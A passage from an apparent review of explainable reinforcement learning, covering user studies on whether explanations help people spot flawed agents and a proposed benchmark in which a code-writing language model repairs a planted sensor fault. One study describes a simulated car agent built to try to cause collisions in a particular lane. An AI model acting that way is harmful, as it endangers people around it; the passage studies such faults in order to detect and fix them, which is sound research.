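Frost and colleagues do not expect the remedy to work when the environment behaves differently everywhere, as it would for a cart on a waxed floor. Filming the cart in every corner of a dry corridor doesn't show how it would move on wax. xSRL has the same limitation because it estimates risk from recorded experience. If all the records come from dry floors and no sensor detects grip, xSRL assigns a waxed floor to the same node as a dry one and gives it the same low risk estimate.

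### Whether explanations help people find faults

Few researchers have tested whether explanations help people catch a bad agent, and their results conflict. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières examined, only 55 included a user study, and only 55 compared their explanations with those from other methods.

The best result comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), in which people without expertise in machine learning had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. The explanations were game images altered so that the agent would have chosen a different action. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these explanations raised the share of people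 who identified the flaw from 57 to 90 percent. The method is well suited to this flaw, because moving the ship in the image has no effect on an agent that cannot see it. The same participants judged the agents with and without explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the agents twice.

Singh and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 70 people and an agent that made coffee in a simulated world. The researchers moved, removed or blocked objects, none of which had happened during training, and participants had to work out why the agent failed. One group also saw generated images of a world in which the agent would have taken the right action. To produce these images, one learned model predicts the result of the right action, and another infers the preceding state from that result. The images significantly improved people's understanding of the agent. This is encouraging for unexpected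 events, but participants diagnosed failures they had already watched, and they chose from a list of 16 combinations that included the correct answer.

In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw simulated car crashes with explanations of which earlier actions would have prevented them. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures, possibly because the task required following longer chains of events, which is often how dangerous states arise.

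Letting people ask questions helps in some cases. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drove normally until it was in a certain lane beside another car, and then tried to cause collisions. Eight graduate students could search recordings for particular situations, and five watched a fixed selection of clips. Rachum and colleagues report that the fixed clips led to more correct first guesses, and that the search became more useful only once people began testing their guesses. The researchers had already described the fault to participants and shown them two examples. Nobody can do that before deployment, and searching recordings cannot find a situation they don't contain.

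Rachum and colleagues propose a more demanding test. They plan to plant a fault in an agent, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5 degrees too high, and give a language model that writes code an explanation method and the job of repairing the agent. The score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where P is the agent's performance. If a broken agent earns 20 points, a fault-free one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. If the same language model reaches 70 points without any explanation, its score is 0.625, so the explanation contributed only 0.125. The comparison with no explanation is what the xSRL study lacked. The benchmark is still a design without results, and a method that helps a language model may not help a person.

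Rachum and colleagues predict that in at least one case an explanation will make the repair worse by directing attention to a real symptom rather than the cause. For example, a graph might correctly show that the cart's risk is highest at the ward door. An engineer could then spend a week improving the cart's steering there, when the fault is a speed sensor that reads too low throughout the building.
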